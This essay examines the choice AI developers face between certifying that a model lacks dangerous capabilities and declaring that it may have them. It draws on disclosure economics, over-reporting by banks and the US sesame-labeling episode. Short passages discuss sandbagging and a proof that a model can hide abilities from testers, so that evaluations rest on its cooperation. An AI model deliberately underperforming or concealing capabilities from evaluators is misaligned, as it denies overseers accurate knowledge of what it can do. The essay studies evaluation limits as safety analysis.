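# When certifying that an AI model lacks dangerous capabilities costs more than declaring that it may have them

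## What it means to prove that a capability is absent

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. The standard example is help with making a biological weapon. After testing, the developer must take one of two positions. It can issue a certification of absence, in which it asserts, with evidence, that the model gives no real help to a novice who wants such a weapon. Or it can make a precautionary declaration, in which it admits that it could not rule this out and accepts whatever restrictions follow. In a precautionary declaration, the developer states that a hazard may be present without showing that it is.

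Precautionary declarations became common in 2025. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Perrigo reported at the time, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that Anthropic had done this with Claude Opus 4.

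Choices of this shape are much older than AI. A food manufacturer may have to keep every trace of an allergen out of a biscuit, or else print that the biscuit may contain some. Sellers of goods that might hold a listed chemical are in a similar position, and so are buyers of minerals that might have come from a war zone. In each trade proof of absence costs money and a declaration may cost very little, so a firm could decide to declare for everything it sells. The result is a blanket declaration, which no longer separates the risky products from the safe ones. (To "disclaim" a hazard, in what follows, means to announce that it may be there. Lawyers often use the word for denying something, which is nearly the opposite.)

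### Thresholds, uplift and tests

Rules about a dangerous capability need a capability threshold, the level that counts as too much. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, covers AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. For such models, the company says it will run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan requests and answers for dangerous material. It will also let only trusted users bypass the classifiers, pay outsiders to look for ways around the safeguards, and maintain a set of security controls. These are attached duties, which a firm takes on when it declares that its model may have the capability. Anthropic describes commitments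 of this form as "if-then" because the safeguards are required only if a model passes the threshold.

The word "significantly" refers to uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other tools such as web search. A model that repeats information available in any library provides no uplift. Uplift is therefore a fact about people using a model, but most tests examine the model alone. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the two for this reason and excludes studies of real-world effect from its definition of a capability evaluation.

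Even a well-meant threshold can be too vague to test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a model that "meaningfully" increases the harm an amateur could do by helping them build a bioweapon. Before anyone can design a test, someone must decide what counts as meaningful and which weapons are in scope. Even then, it would be unethical to test whether amateurs can build the weapon, and researchers who came close to doing so could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They instead use proxy tasks, which are harmless but require similar skills. Bengio and colleagues mention making pharmaceuticals and culturing low-risk bacteria. A multiple-choice test on the steps of synthesising a pathogen is cheaper, but less similar to building a weapon.

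A rule-out evaluation is a test meant to show that a model is below a threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives an invented example. A developer registers in advance, with an outside party, a mark of 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, which is about what science undergraduates score. Picking an answer from a list is much easier than guiding someone at a bench, so the developer may treat a lower score as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score, however high, is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, so the developer would do more testing rather than conclude that the danger is real.

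Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, objects that the phrase "dangerous capabilities" confuses an ability with its use, since most capabilities can be dangerous in some application and some "dangerous" ones have good uses. For biology, the objection is partly right. Skill at fixing failed virology experiments helps vaccine researchers as well as attackers, so no developer can certify that a model lacks it without giving up a useful product. This is partly why thresholds refer to help for a particular kind of person with a particular kind of weapon, and partly why they are hard to test.

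### Why failure proves less than success

A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and effort used in that test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can therefore establish the least a model can do, but not the most. Its best example is a benchmark of software flaws on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of the flaws of one common type. A later project gave the same model a better scaffold, the surrounding software through which a model uses tools and works in steps. The model then exploited 71 per cent of those flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several, so the first score was far below what it could do.

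Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. A test that finds no dangerous capability is only about as informative as the elicitation behind it. Some companies account for this in their procedures. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commits the company to a second, deeper round of tests, using all three techniques, whenever preliminary tests "cannot rule out" a hazardous skill. The deeper round takes time and skilled staff, and a company could avoid much of that expense by immediately declaring that its model may have the skill.

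Harder elicitation helps reveal skills that testers have overlooked. It is less certain to work against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests checking whether a short course of further training brings out the hidden skill. Barnett and Thiergart reply that testers cannot train a model towards abilities no human has, since they have no examples to train it on. That objection matters less when the concern is a model helping novices with weapons, because experts by definition already have the relevant knowledge.

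Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, formally proves this asymmetry by treating any agent, whether model or tester, as able to tell some inputs apart and not others. If the model draws every distinction the tester draws and some finer ones, it can ignore the finer ones and answer exactly as a weaker model would. If the model cannot tell apart two inputs that the tester can, it must give both the same reply, and a tester who tries both will notice. Testing therefore exposes distinctions the model cannot draw, but it does not reveal extra ones that the model ignores. Mahran concludes that a developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability has to assume the model's cooperation.

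The proof concerns an idealised agent without memory. It covers the agent's ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. It shows that concealment is possible in principle, but not how often real models conceal anything.

For misuse by people, a lower standard than strict absence may also be enough. Barnett and Thiergart grant that an attacker can't do harm with a capability they can't bring out of the model. Testers then only need to be better than the attackers at finding it, and against amateurs they probably are, since they can work with versions of the model that have had no safety training. But testers also have to think of the routes an attacker might take, which Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations do. The developer must also keep the model's trained parameters from attackers, who could otherwise retrain the model at leisure.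 A developer that keeps its parameters secure can hope to certify that people of a given skill level will not get dangerous help from the model, but this claim depends on the likely users and the company's security as well as on the model.

Proxy tasks partly reverse the pattern so far, in which success looked conclusive and failure inconclusive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the researcher Luca Righetti's view that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology falls far short of enabling a non-expert to build a working weapon. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, interpret the published biology benchmarks the same way, treating low scores as reassuring and high scores as ambiguous.

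Righetti seems to contradict Barnett and Thiergart, but they are discussing different things. Passing a test shows that the model can do the tested task, but not that a novice using the model could do the far harder task it stands in for. Failing an easy proxy is good evidence that the novice could not do the harder task, provided the elicitation was serious. Once models improve enough to pass the easy proxies, the developer loses this easily obtained evidence of absence without gaining proof of presence, so "We cannot rule it out" literally describes what the developer knows.

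When a test cannot settle whether a model is dangerous, what happens next depends on who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, so a developer could release a model after an inconclusive test. Miotti and Wasil, whom the same review contrasts with him, want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as firms in other high-risk sectors do. Ideally, they would want a developer to understand how its system reaches conclusions, but they acknowledge that this is not possible in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, has said that evaluations cannot yet serve as a "certification" that a system is safe. Developers may therefore be unable to meet a strict requirement to prove that a capability is absent, however much they spend.

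### Five answers to a demand for proof

A firm in that position, in any industry, has five courses open to it.

1. Certify: gather the evidence and assert that the hazard is absent.
2. Issue a bare warning: announce that the hazard may be present, and change nothing else.
3. Declare and accept attached duties: make the announcement and install the safeguards that go with it.
4. Make the hazard real: put it into the product on purpose, so that the declaration is true, as some American bakers did when they added sesame to bread.
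5. Withdraw the product: stop selling it, or never release it.

The wording of a rule determines which of these options a developer has. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the stricter safeguards were in place. Only warning that a model might have dangerous capabilities would not have met either condition.

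"Sufficiently far away" also means that a model must be below the threshold by some margin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends a margin because tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. This is sensible, but some models that are below the threshold will fall within the margin, and their developers will declare a hazard that does not exist. A cautious rule is supposed to produce some over-declaring, so finding some does not mean that the rule has failed.

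### When a declaration stops tracking risk

Rules that require proof of absence may lead firms to make declarations that no longer track risk. We can test for this in each case by comparing *r*, the share of risky products for which firms make a declaration, with *s*, the share of safe products for which they do. Someone who sees a declaration should multiply the odds that the product is risky by *r*/*s*. If firms declare for nine in ten of the risky products and three in ten of the safe ones, the odds triple. If they declare for everything, *r* and *s* are both one, and a declaration doesn't change the odds.

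The evidence for such a collapse would be that every firm declares that its models may have dangerous capabilities, whatever its tests show. Universal declaration would not be enough by itself, because if every leading model really had crossed a threshold, each declaration would be accurate. A firm would show that its declarations don't depend on its models' capabilities if it declared for its weak models as readily as for its strong ones, or if it stopped testing because the results no longer affected what it would announce.

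Declarations would be evidence against the collapse if they differed between models in line with the test results and placed a burden on the firm making them. A firm that must pay for safeguards, and perhaps annoy legitimate users with refusals, has a reason to clear a model when it honestly can. It has no such reason if it only has to print a warning.

Costly duties can also have the opposite effect and lead firms to make too few declarations. Ho and Berg point out that AI companies may have an incentive to test or report too little to avoid the friction that safeguards bring. When a firm does this, the absence of a declaration about a model misleads people just as a warning on every product would. A low rate of declarations therefore has to be judged alongside how hard the firm looked for dangerous capabilities.

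A declaration can do some good without being informative. If a developer declares that every model it releases may have dangerous capabilities, and puts working safeguards on all of them, the public doesn't learn which models are dangerous, but an attacker still faces safeguards on each one. Without the safeguards, the same declarations would neither inform the public nor protect it.

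## The economics of certifying and of warning

The economists who first studied proof of quality argued that in some markets nobody has to demand proof, because buyers assume the worst about any seller who doesn't offer it. This holds only under strict conditions, and at least one of them fails when a hazard is expensive to rule out.

### Why a silent seller looks like a bad one

Suppose buyers cannot tell good products from bad, so they pay a price that reflects average quality. Sellers of better products lose out and may leave the market. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered certification as an alternative to leaving. The sellers with the best products have the most to gain from a certificate, so they buy one first. The average quality of the uncertified products then drops, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to buy certificates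 too, and the process, in Viscusi's phrase, "unravels from the top down".

Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give a numerical example of the rounds. Students' grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and each student can show a transcript or keep it private. If only students above 3.8 show theirs, an employer can work out that the others average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would then do better by showing a transcript. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 show theirs too. This continues until only the student with a 2.0 has nothing to gain.

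Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the same thing happens with a single seller and no competitors. In his example, a seller offers closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can be vague but cannot lie, since the buyer will count the apples later. If the seller says a box holds at least six, the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Knowing this, the seller gives the true number.

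Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result in *Good News and Bad News*. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", treating whatever the salesman withholds as unfavourable. The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything relevant.

If this reasoning applied to hazards, a baker who could prove at no cost that a loaf contained no sesame would do so, shoppers would assume that every other loaf contained some, and no labeling law would be necessary. Grossman drew that conclusion for cases where disclosure costs nothing, and told readers to treat it with "extreme caution" elsewhere.

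Milgrom noted that his proof requires the buyer to verify both the data and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He also showed that if the buyer can absorb only some of the results, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. The buyer can correct for the missing results because he knows how many there are, but someone who reads five published safety tests without knowing that the developer ran twenty cannot.

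### What stops the unravelling

Proof usually costs something. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia, in a paper of 1983, each added a cost of disclosure, and with it the unravelling stops partway. In Smith's version, a seller who pays *c* to prove a quality of *x* ends up with *x* − *c*. A seller who stays silent gets the average quality of all the silent sellers. The seller who is just indifferent between the two has quality *T*, where

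*T* − *c* = the average quality of all sellers below *T*.

For the students, that average is (2.0 + *T*)/2, so *T* = 2.0 + 2*c*. If a transcript costs the equivalent of 0.3 grade points, everyone below 2.6 stays silent and employers treat them all as a 2.3. If it costs 1.0 or more, nobody shows one. The silent range is twice as wide as the cost because each student who joins the silent group raises its average, which makes silence more attractive to the next student up. Employers can therefore no longer assume that a silent student is the worst in the class.

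The cost can include both the price of the test and the harm from rivals learning something useful. According to Zhu's slides on *Verrecchia (1983)*, the disclosure threshold falls as the cost falls, which might explain why firms publish some figures late.

Governments should not necessarily push for more proof. Jovanovic found that markets already produce too much disclosure, and that the best policy would be to subsidise sales made without it. Smith's notes suggest that this is because, with risk-neutral investors, disclosure leaves the average price unchanged. The silent firms lose whatever a disclosing firm gains from looking better, so the money spent on proof is a pure loss to firms as a group. Jovanovic warned that his results seem to depend on special features of the model, in particular the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. They also apply poorly where a hazard injures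 people who took no part in the sale. Still, a rule can lead to more certification than is worth its cost, and models that assume proof is free exclude this possibility.

A firm may also have no evidence to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the firm's future earnings. One answer, as Smith presents it, is that some managers don't have the information and can't prove that they don't. Suppose half the students have no transcript at all. Many silent students are then average, and employers can't tell them apart from students who are hiding poor grades. With these numbers, students with transcripts stay silent if their grades are below about 2.83, and employers treat every silent student as a 2.83, well above the 2.0 that full unravelling would assign. The unravelling result assumes that all sellers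 know the quality of their own goods, as Asseyer and Weksler note in *Certification Design with Common Values*.

Developers often don't know whether their AI model has a dangerous capability, because a test for it may not settle the question. A developer with a worrying result could therefore stay quiet and be mistaken for one with no result. A rule that requires every developer who cannot certify its model to make a declaration ends this silence, but developers with a worrying result and developers with none can still both declare that they "could not rule it out".

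Outside certifiers are the obvious remedy, but they have their own interests. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains. In Grossman's apple example, suppose apples sell for a dollar each, sellers can't prove the count themselves, and one certifier offers a stamp that means only that a box isn't empty. Buyers treat an unstamped box as empty and pay about $50, the average value, for a stamped one, so any seller with at least one apple will pay nearly $50 for the stamp. The certifier takes almost all the money while telling buyers almost nothing. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation.

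Voluntary labels tend to be coarse. According to *Coarse Grades*, pass-or-fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory typically keep exact test results confidential. The American government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use.

Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, separate two functions that Lizzeri's model combines. A certifier can reveal what a seller already knows by offering a menu of certificates and observing which one the seller chooses. It can also run tests that produce evidence nobody had. They find that a monopoly certifier fully reveals what sellers know but makes its tests less informative than it could, even when tests cost it nothing. Sellers with good products benefit most from an informative test, so if the certifier includes one in the contract meant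 for weak sellers, strong sellers will be tempted to take that contract, and the certifier must give up income to prevent this. Developers are often as uncertain as everyone else about a model's dangerous capabilities, so the public needs the new evidence that tests produce. A publicly funded tester has less reason to limit that evidence.

### When a warning is cheaper than a test

In all of these models a firm either proves its quality or stays silent. Many hazard rules remove the option of silence and let the firm announce that the hazard may be present. Grossman described a related problem in American securities law, which requires a company that issues shares to disclose every material fact. After a loss, investors can sue over something the company left out and search its records for evidence. To protect itself, the company discloses so much, some of it irrelevant, that the disclosures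 may become too noisy to reveal quality. A food maker that fears a suit over an unlisted allergen has much the same motive.

A simple calculation, which uses invented numbers and does not come from any of the papers above, illustrates when this motive prevails. Testing a product for the hazard costs *K*, and the product passes with probability *q*. A product that passes still has the hazard with probability *m*, in which case the firm pays a penalty *L* for its false claim. Declaring that the hazard may be present costs *D* in total, including lost sales and the duties that come with the declaration.

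A firm that declares at once pays *D*. A firm that tests first always pays *K*. If the product passes, the firm certifies it and faces an expected penalty of *mL*. If the product fails, the firm has to declare after all. Its expected cost is *K* + *qmL* + (1 − *q*)*D*, which is less than *D* only if

*D* > *K*/*q* + *mL*.

The first term on the right is the firm's average spending on testing for each certificate it obtains. The second is the expected penalty per certificate.

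Take *K* = 10, *q* = 0.5, *m* = 0.02 and *L* = 500. The right-hand side is 20 + 10 = 30. If the firm only has to issue a bare warning, which costs 1, it does so without testing, because testing first would cost 15.5 on average. If a declaration triggers safeguards that cost 50, the firm tests first, because testing lowers its average cost to 40.

Cheaper tests would not change the first result. Even if the test were free, a certificate would carry an expected penalty of 10, while a warning would cost 1. In the models of Jovanovic and Verrecchia, lowering the cost of proof leads to more proof, but the proof in those models is never wrong. Here, a regulator who wanted certificates would have to raise the cost of warnings, reduce the penalty, or find a test that is wrong in fewer than one in 500 passes. This matters for AI because even an expensive study of whether a model gives novices real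 help can give the wrong answer.

The cost of declaring also affects which firms declare. With *D* at 50, testing pays for any firm that puts its chance of passing above one in four. Less confident firms declare without testing, so riskier products are still more likely to be declared. With *D* at 1, testing never pays, however safe a firm believes its product is. A high *D* also encourages the lax testing that Ho and Berg warn of. An easy test raises *q*, but it also raises *m*, so the firm gains less from it if someone enforces the penalty.

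*D* may also fall as more firms issue warnings. A bare warning is expensive for the first firm to print one, because customers can switch to a rival's product. Once most rivals print it too, customers have few alternatives and less reason to pay attention, so adding the warning costs the next firm less. Blanket warnings could probably spread this way even in an industry where most firms would have preferred to certify.

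### What a reader can learn from a warning

Suppose 50 of 1,000 products are hazardous, and all 50 carry a warning. How much a shopper can learn from a warning then depends only on how many of the 950 harmless products also carry one.

| Share of harmless products with a warning | Products with a warning | Chance that a product with a warning is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100% |
| 1% | about 60 | 84% |
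| 10% | 145 | 34% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 5% |

If every hazardous product and only a tenth of the harmless ones carry a warning, a shopper who sees one faces a risk of about 34 per cent, nearly seven times the 5 per cent that applies when every product has one. Warnings lose most of their informativeness while needless ones are still rare, because harmless products outnumber hazardous ones by nineteen to one and even a low rate of needless warnings is enough to outnumber the real ones.

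The absence of a warning stays useful for longer. When half of the harmless products carry a warning, a shopper can still choose from 475 that don't, all of them safe, but if every harmless product carries one, none are left. Firms that warn without testing also never learn which of their products are hazardous, so that information is missing from their own records as well as from the labels.

### Evidence on over-warning

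The most direct study of this concerns bank reporting. Since 1996 American banks have had to report any activity they consider suspicious. The authorities fine them for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one. Takáts (2006) modelled the result in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. A bank will report even a transaction that looks innocent if the report costs less than the expected fine, which is the chance that the transaction is laundering, times the chance that investigators discover this, times the fine. If a report costs $1, the chance of laundering is one in a hundred and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the bank will report every transaction once the fine exceeds $1,000.

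At that point the reports no longer help investigators choose where to look. In the model, as the fine increases, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to their original low level. Takáts (2011), in the published version of *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, sums this up as more reports meaning less information.

The American figures partly fit the theory. Reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the sums laundered stayed flat. In 2005 the Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, worried that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as "the key to avoiding regulatory and criminal scrutiny", whether or not the conduct was suspicious. FinCEN didn't levy its first fines for failing to file reports until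 2002, three years after prosecutions peaked, but other fines had been rising since 1996, so the timing is still consistent with the theory. A few national totals can't rule out other explanations, though, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers his policy advice as suggestions.

Italian data, however, show that pressure on firms to report doesn't always just add low-quality reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential records on the number and quality of reports to compare banks before and after on-site inspections. Banks filed more reports after inspections, especially when the authority followed up, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. One plausible reason is that an inspector can examine how a bank decides what to report, while a fine for a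 missed case punishes only the outcome.

Takáts proposes smaller fines, or a fee for every report. Each extra report makes the others less valuable, and the fee makes a bank bear some of that harm. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole. In the decision rule, both a fee and attached duties raise *D*, but duties have the advantage that the money spent on them buys protection.

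He believes product warnings work like bank reports. A missing warning can lead to a lawsuit, while a needless one has no easily identifiable victim. As evidence that customers stop paying attention, he notes that people accept terms of service without looking at them. That observation is fair, but it doesn't measure how much people discount a warning about serious harm.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) provides better evidence on how people treat silence. In its experiment, one player held private information and could reveal it to another player or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and those who expected trusting receivers withheld accordingly. This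 undermines the case for relying on unravelling, particularly for rare disasters, where the public gets hardly any feedback. A rule that makes firms either certify or declare at least removes the option of saying nothing.

### Whether catastrophic harm justifies over-declaring

The main objection to worrying about needless declarations is that each one wastes some money, while a missed hazard could kill thousands of people. On this view, firms should declare far more often than the actual hazards warrant, and a rule that makes them do so is working.

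The objection mostly fails for bare warnings, however large the harm, because a warning prevents harm only if somebody acts differently on seeing it. If every product carries one, a reader who knows the trade faces the same 5 per cent risk as before and has no reason to act differently. People who had no idea that the whole category was risky are an exception, but one general announcement would serve them as well as a label on every product.

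The objection can succeed if declarations come with safeguards, and the decision rule shows when. Let *H*, the harm to society that the safeguards would avert if the hazard were real, replace the firm's penalty *L*, and let *D* be the cost to society of the safeguards. With the other numbers unchanged, testing first is better than safeguarding everything only if 50 > 20 + 0.02*H*, or *H* is below 1,500. Above 1,500, the harm from hazards the test misses exceeds what the test saves by avoiding unnecessary safeguards, so firms should declare for every product and install the safeguards, even though many of the products don't need them.

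The crossing point depends on the quality of the test and of the safeguards. If the test were wrong in one pass in a thousand instead of one in fifty, it would be worth running for any *H* up to 30,000. If the safeguards averted only half the harm, the damage from a real hazard would have to be twice as large before blanket safeguards made sense. So the case for over-declaring is strongest where the harm is vast, tests are unreliable, and safeguards are cheap and effective. Biological weapons plausibly meet the first two conditions. Whether safeguards are cheap and effective enough depends on the model, and they may avert very little harm if anyone can download and retrain it.

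Takáts concludes, seemingly to the contrary, that fines on banks should fall as the harm from money laundering grows. He reasons that the government investigates harder when the harm is greater, so an unreported crime is more likely to be discovered. If the fine stays the same, banks are under more pressure to report and may report everything. This argument applies where a limited number of people have to sort through the reports and act on them. A government agency that used developers' declarations to choose which models to examine would have the same difficulty sorting them if every developer declared. Safeguards that run automatically on every model don't require anyone to sort declarations.

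Lawmakers can easily get the combination wrong. When a hazard is severe, they may raise the penalty for a false certificate without changing the cost of declaring. In the example, raising the penalty from 500 to 5,000 means that testing pays only when *D* is above 120, so the firm with safeguards costing 50 stops testing. That is the right outcome if *H* is above 1,500 and the safeguards work. But if a bare warning satisfies the rule, the higher penalty only gives firms another reason to print one.

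Even where blanket safeguards are justified, the sum covers only the test that decides whether to install them. A developer must still learn what its model can do to judge how strong the safeguards need to be, but a rule that makes declarations automatic gives it no reason to investigate.

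## Sesame in American bread after 2023

On 23 April 2021 President Biden signed the FASTER Act, which added sesame to the eight "major allergens" that American food law already recognised, such as milk, wheat and peanuts. Food makers had until 1 January 2023 to comply. About 1.6 million Americans are allergic to sesame. Before the Act, according to Michigan Public's *A sesame allergy law has made it harder to avoid the seed*, a manufacturer could put sesame in a spice blend and list only "spice". The Act made it easier to shop for many packaged foods, as families with sesame allergies had expected, but several of the largest commercial bakers began adding sesame to bread that had never contained it.

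### Ingredients and accidents

The labeling law requires manufacturers that use sesame as an ingredient to name it in the ingredient list or in a "Contains" statement next to the list. Sesame that gets into a food by accident needs no label, according to the food lawyers at Keller and Heckman. They add that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, lets a firm declare sesame as an ingredient only if the firm added it on purpose.

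Separate food-safety regulations cover cross-contact, the unintended transfer of an allergen from one food to another during production. Manufacturers must prevent it through good manufacturing practices and preventive controls such as cleaning and separation. They may also choose to print a "may contain" warning, but this does not excuse them from the controls.

A baker who sold a plain bun with no mention of sesame therefore came close to certifying that it contained none. If the FDA found traces in the bun, the baker could face a recall.

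### Why bakers added sesame

Many bakeries make seeded and plain buns on the same equipment. Sesame is small and light, and bakers usually scatter it on top of the dough, so loose seeds spread through the machinery. The American Bakers Association's *The Faster Act* gives the example of a shared oven several hundred feet long. Nathan Mirdamadi, a food-safety consultant, said in the Los Angeles Times' *New label law has unintended effect* that it was as if bakers had to "go to the beach and remove all the sand". Washing the equipment adds moisture, which Mirdamadi warned in BakeryAndSnacks' *FDA allergen threshold guidance could reduce liability for food brands* (2026) can let *Salmonella* grow in a plant that makes dry foods.

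Testing the finished bread doesn't solve the problem either, because allergen traces are unevenly spread and a sample can easily miss a clump, as Food Safety Magazine reported from FDA meetings in February 2026. A clean result for ten buns is weak evidence that the next thousand are free of sesame.

The bakers also had reason to fear recalls. The FDA recorded 115 recalls over sesame between January 2012 and September 2024, 46 per cent of them in 2023. A "may contain" label offered limited protection. The FDA typically expects a recall for traces of an allergen even when the package carries that warning, according to Eric Dell, head of the American Bakers Association.

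Adding a little sesame flour to the dough removed most of these difficulties. With sesame as an ingredient, the baker could lawfully declare it, and a stray seed from another product no longer made the label wrong. The baker also no longer had to prevent cross-contact with sesame in that bun, because the FDA defines cross-contact as the accidental entry of an allergen into a food whose recipe doesn't include it. The baker still had to keep out other undeclared allergens, such as milk.

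Certifying bread as free of sesame was expensive, and the certification could still turn out to be wrong. Bakers who declared sesame instead added a little sesame flour and lost the customers who avoid it. Kalaitzandonakes, Ridley and Endres, in *Unintended Consequences of Allergen Food Labeling*, cite an estimate that 0.23 per cent of consumers, or about one in 430, are allergic to sesame. Bakers probably lose somewhat more business than that, since one allergic child can change what a whole household buys.

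Dell told members of Congress that the bakers' motive was "consumer safety, not cost savings", according to Manufacturing Dive. The two motives are hard to separate here. If a shared line regularly leaves sesame in plain buns, a truthful declaration protects allergic customers who read it. A separate line would also protect them and give them a bun they could eat, but it would cost more.

### Which companies did it

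Some bakers acted well before the deadline. United States Bakery, which makes Franz bread, told customers in March 2022 that it would add a small amount of sesame flour to all its hamburger and hot dog buns and rolls. Pan-O-Gold, which supplies schools and shops across the Midwest, did the same to its products. One of its managers told a parent that its bakeries were not set up for the cleaning that allergen control requires. Olive Garden added what it called a minimal amount of sesame flour to its breadsticks in December 2022, and Wendy's added sesame to its buns and French toast sticks.

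Flowers Foods, whose brands include Wonder and Nature's Own, put sesame flour in all its buns, rolls and hoagies but printed a "may contain" warning on its loaves, according to Allergic Living, a magazine for people with food allergies.

The chicken restaurant chain Chick-fil-A said it learned of the change from its bread suppliers. It told customers that the suppliers could not guarantee their lines were free of sesame "even after intensified cleaning", Food Fix's *The great sesame debacle* reported. Jason Linde of FARE, an allergy charity, argued that companies of that size had the purchasing power to make bakers keep sesame out. Chick-fil-A countered that no sesame-free supplier could consistently provide enough bread.

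FARE had worked for years to get the Act passed, and Linde said industry gave no hint of this response while lawmakers were negotiating it. But there was a precedent in 2016, when Kellogg's added traces of peanut flour to some cookies and crackers, and customers protested.

### How much bread changed

Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues provide the best measurement. They searched a Department of Agriculture database, whose products make up about 85 per cent of American food and drink sales, for products whose ingredient lists gained or lost sesame between 2017 and October 2024. They found 240 additions and 182 removals, with 59 per cent of the additions and half of the removals occurring in 2023.

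Bread differed sharply from other food. Breads and buns made up 69 per cent of the additions but 30 per cent of the removals.

| Type of product | Added sesame | Removed sesame |
|---|---|---|
| Breads and buns | about 166 | about 55 |
| All other food | about 74 | about 127 |

Three breads gained sesame for every one that lost it, while in other food removals clearly outnumbered additions. The difficulty of cleaning is a likely reason the same law had opposite effects. A soup maker who drops sesame from one recipe can often get it out of the plant, but a baker cannot do so while still selling seeded buns.

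These figures don't give the share of American breads that declare sesame, because the researchers left out every product that never contained it. They also counted a bun sold in every state the same as a local one. They found that more than 95 per cent of the products with sesame had contained it all along. The practice was common enough among large bakers to matter to allergic shoppers, but the evidence doesn't show that most bread now contains sesame.

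### The complaint to the FDA

On 30 January 2023 the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that had first petitioned for sesame labeling in 2014, asked the FDA to stop the practice. CSPI's *FDA urged to prohibit food companies from intentionally adding an allergen* argues that food-safety rules require manufacturers to identify and reduce risks, and that a firm that responds to a risk of stray sesame by adding sesame does the opposite. CSPI also warned that nothing would prevent companies from doing the same with peanuts or milk.

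The FDA refused that request on 26 July 2023, according to Keller and Heckman's *Allergen Labeling*. The controls apply to allergens that enter food unintentionally, and the labeling law requires only that a firm disclose the allergens it uses, so neither prevents a baker from adding sesame as an ingredient. CSPI's reading still has some force, because the controls exist to protect allergic people.

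In *An Update on Sesame Allergen Labeling on Food Packages*, FDA commissioner Califf (2023) acknowledged that bakers who added and declared sesame were complying with the disclosure law. He said the FDA did not support the result, and that he didn't think anyone had foreseen that there would be fewer safe products. In September 2023 the FDA published updated draft guidance with examples of how to control cross-contact, and encouraged firms to follow it instead of adding sesame. It issued two final guidance documents on allergens in January 2025. Such guidance describes the agency's current thinking, and bakers still choose their own recipes.

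Members of Congress also tried persuasion. In a May 2023 letter published by Senator Wyden's office, they reminded the American Bakers Association that it had publicly agreed, after the Act became law, that handling sesame as an allergen should not be a problem for bakers.

### The Bimbo dispute

Bimbo Bakeries USA, the country's largest commercial baker, declared sesame on the labels of some bread that had none. In October 2023, FDA inspectors found four kinds of Sara Lee loaf labeled this way at the company's Phoenix bakery. At its bakery in Topeka, Kansas, inspectors found a Brownberry loaf whose label listed walnuts, almonds and hazelnuts that were not in the recipe.

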